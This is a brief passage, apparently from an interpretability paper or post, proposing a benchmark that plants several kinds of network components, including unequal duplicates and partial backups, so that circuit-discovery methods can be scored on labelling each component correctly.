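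A more useful benchmark would plant all five kinds of component from the table in the same network, with duplicates of unequal strength and backups that only partly compensate for a lost component. It would also need natural inputs that silence a primary component and others that don't. Researchers could then score a method on whether it labels each component correctly, as well as on whether its circuit works.
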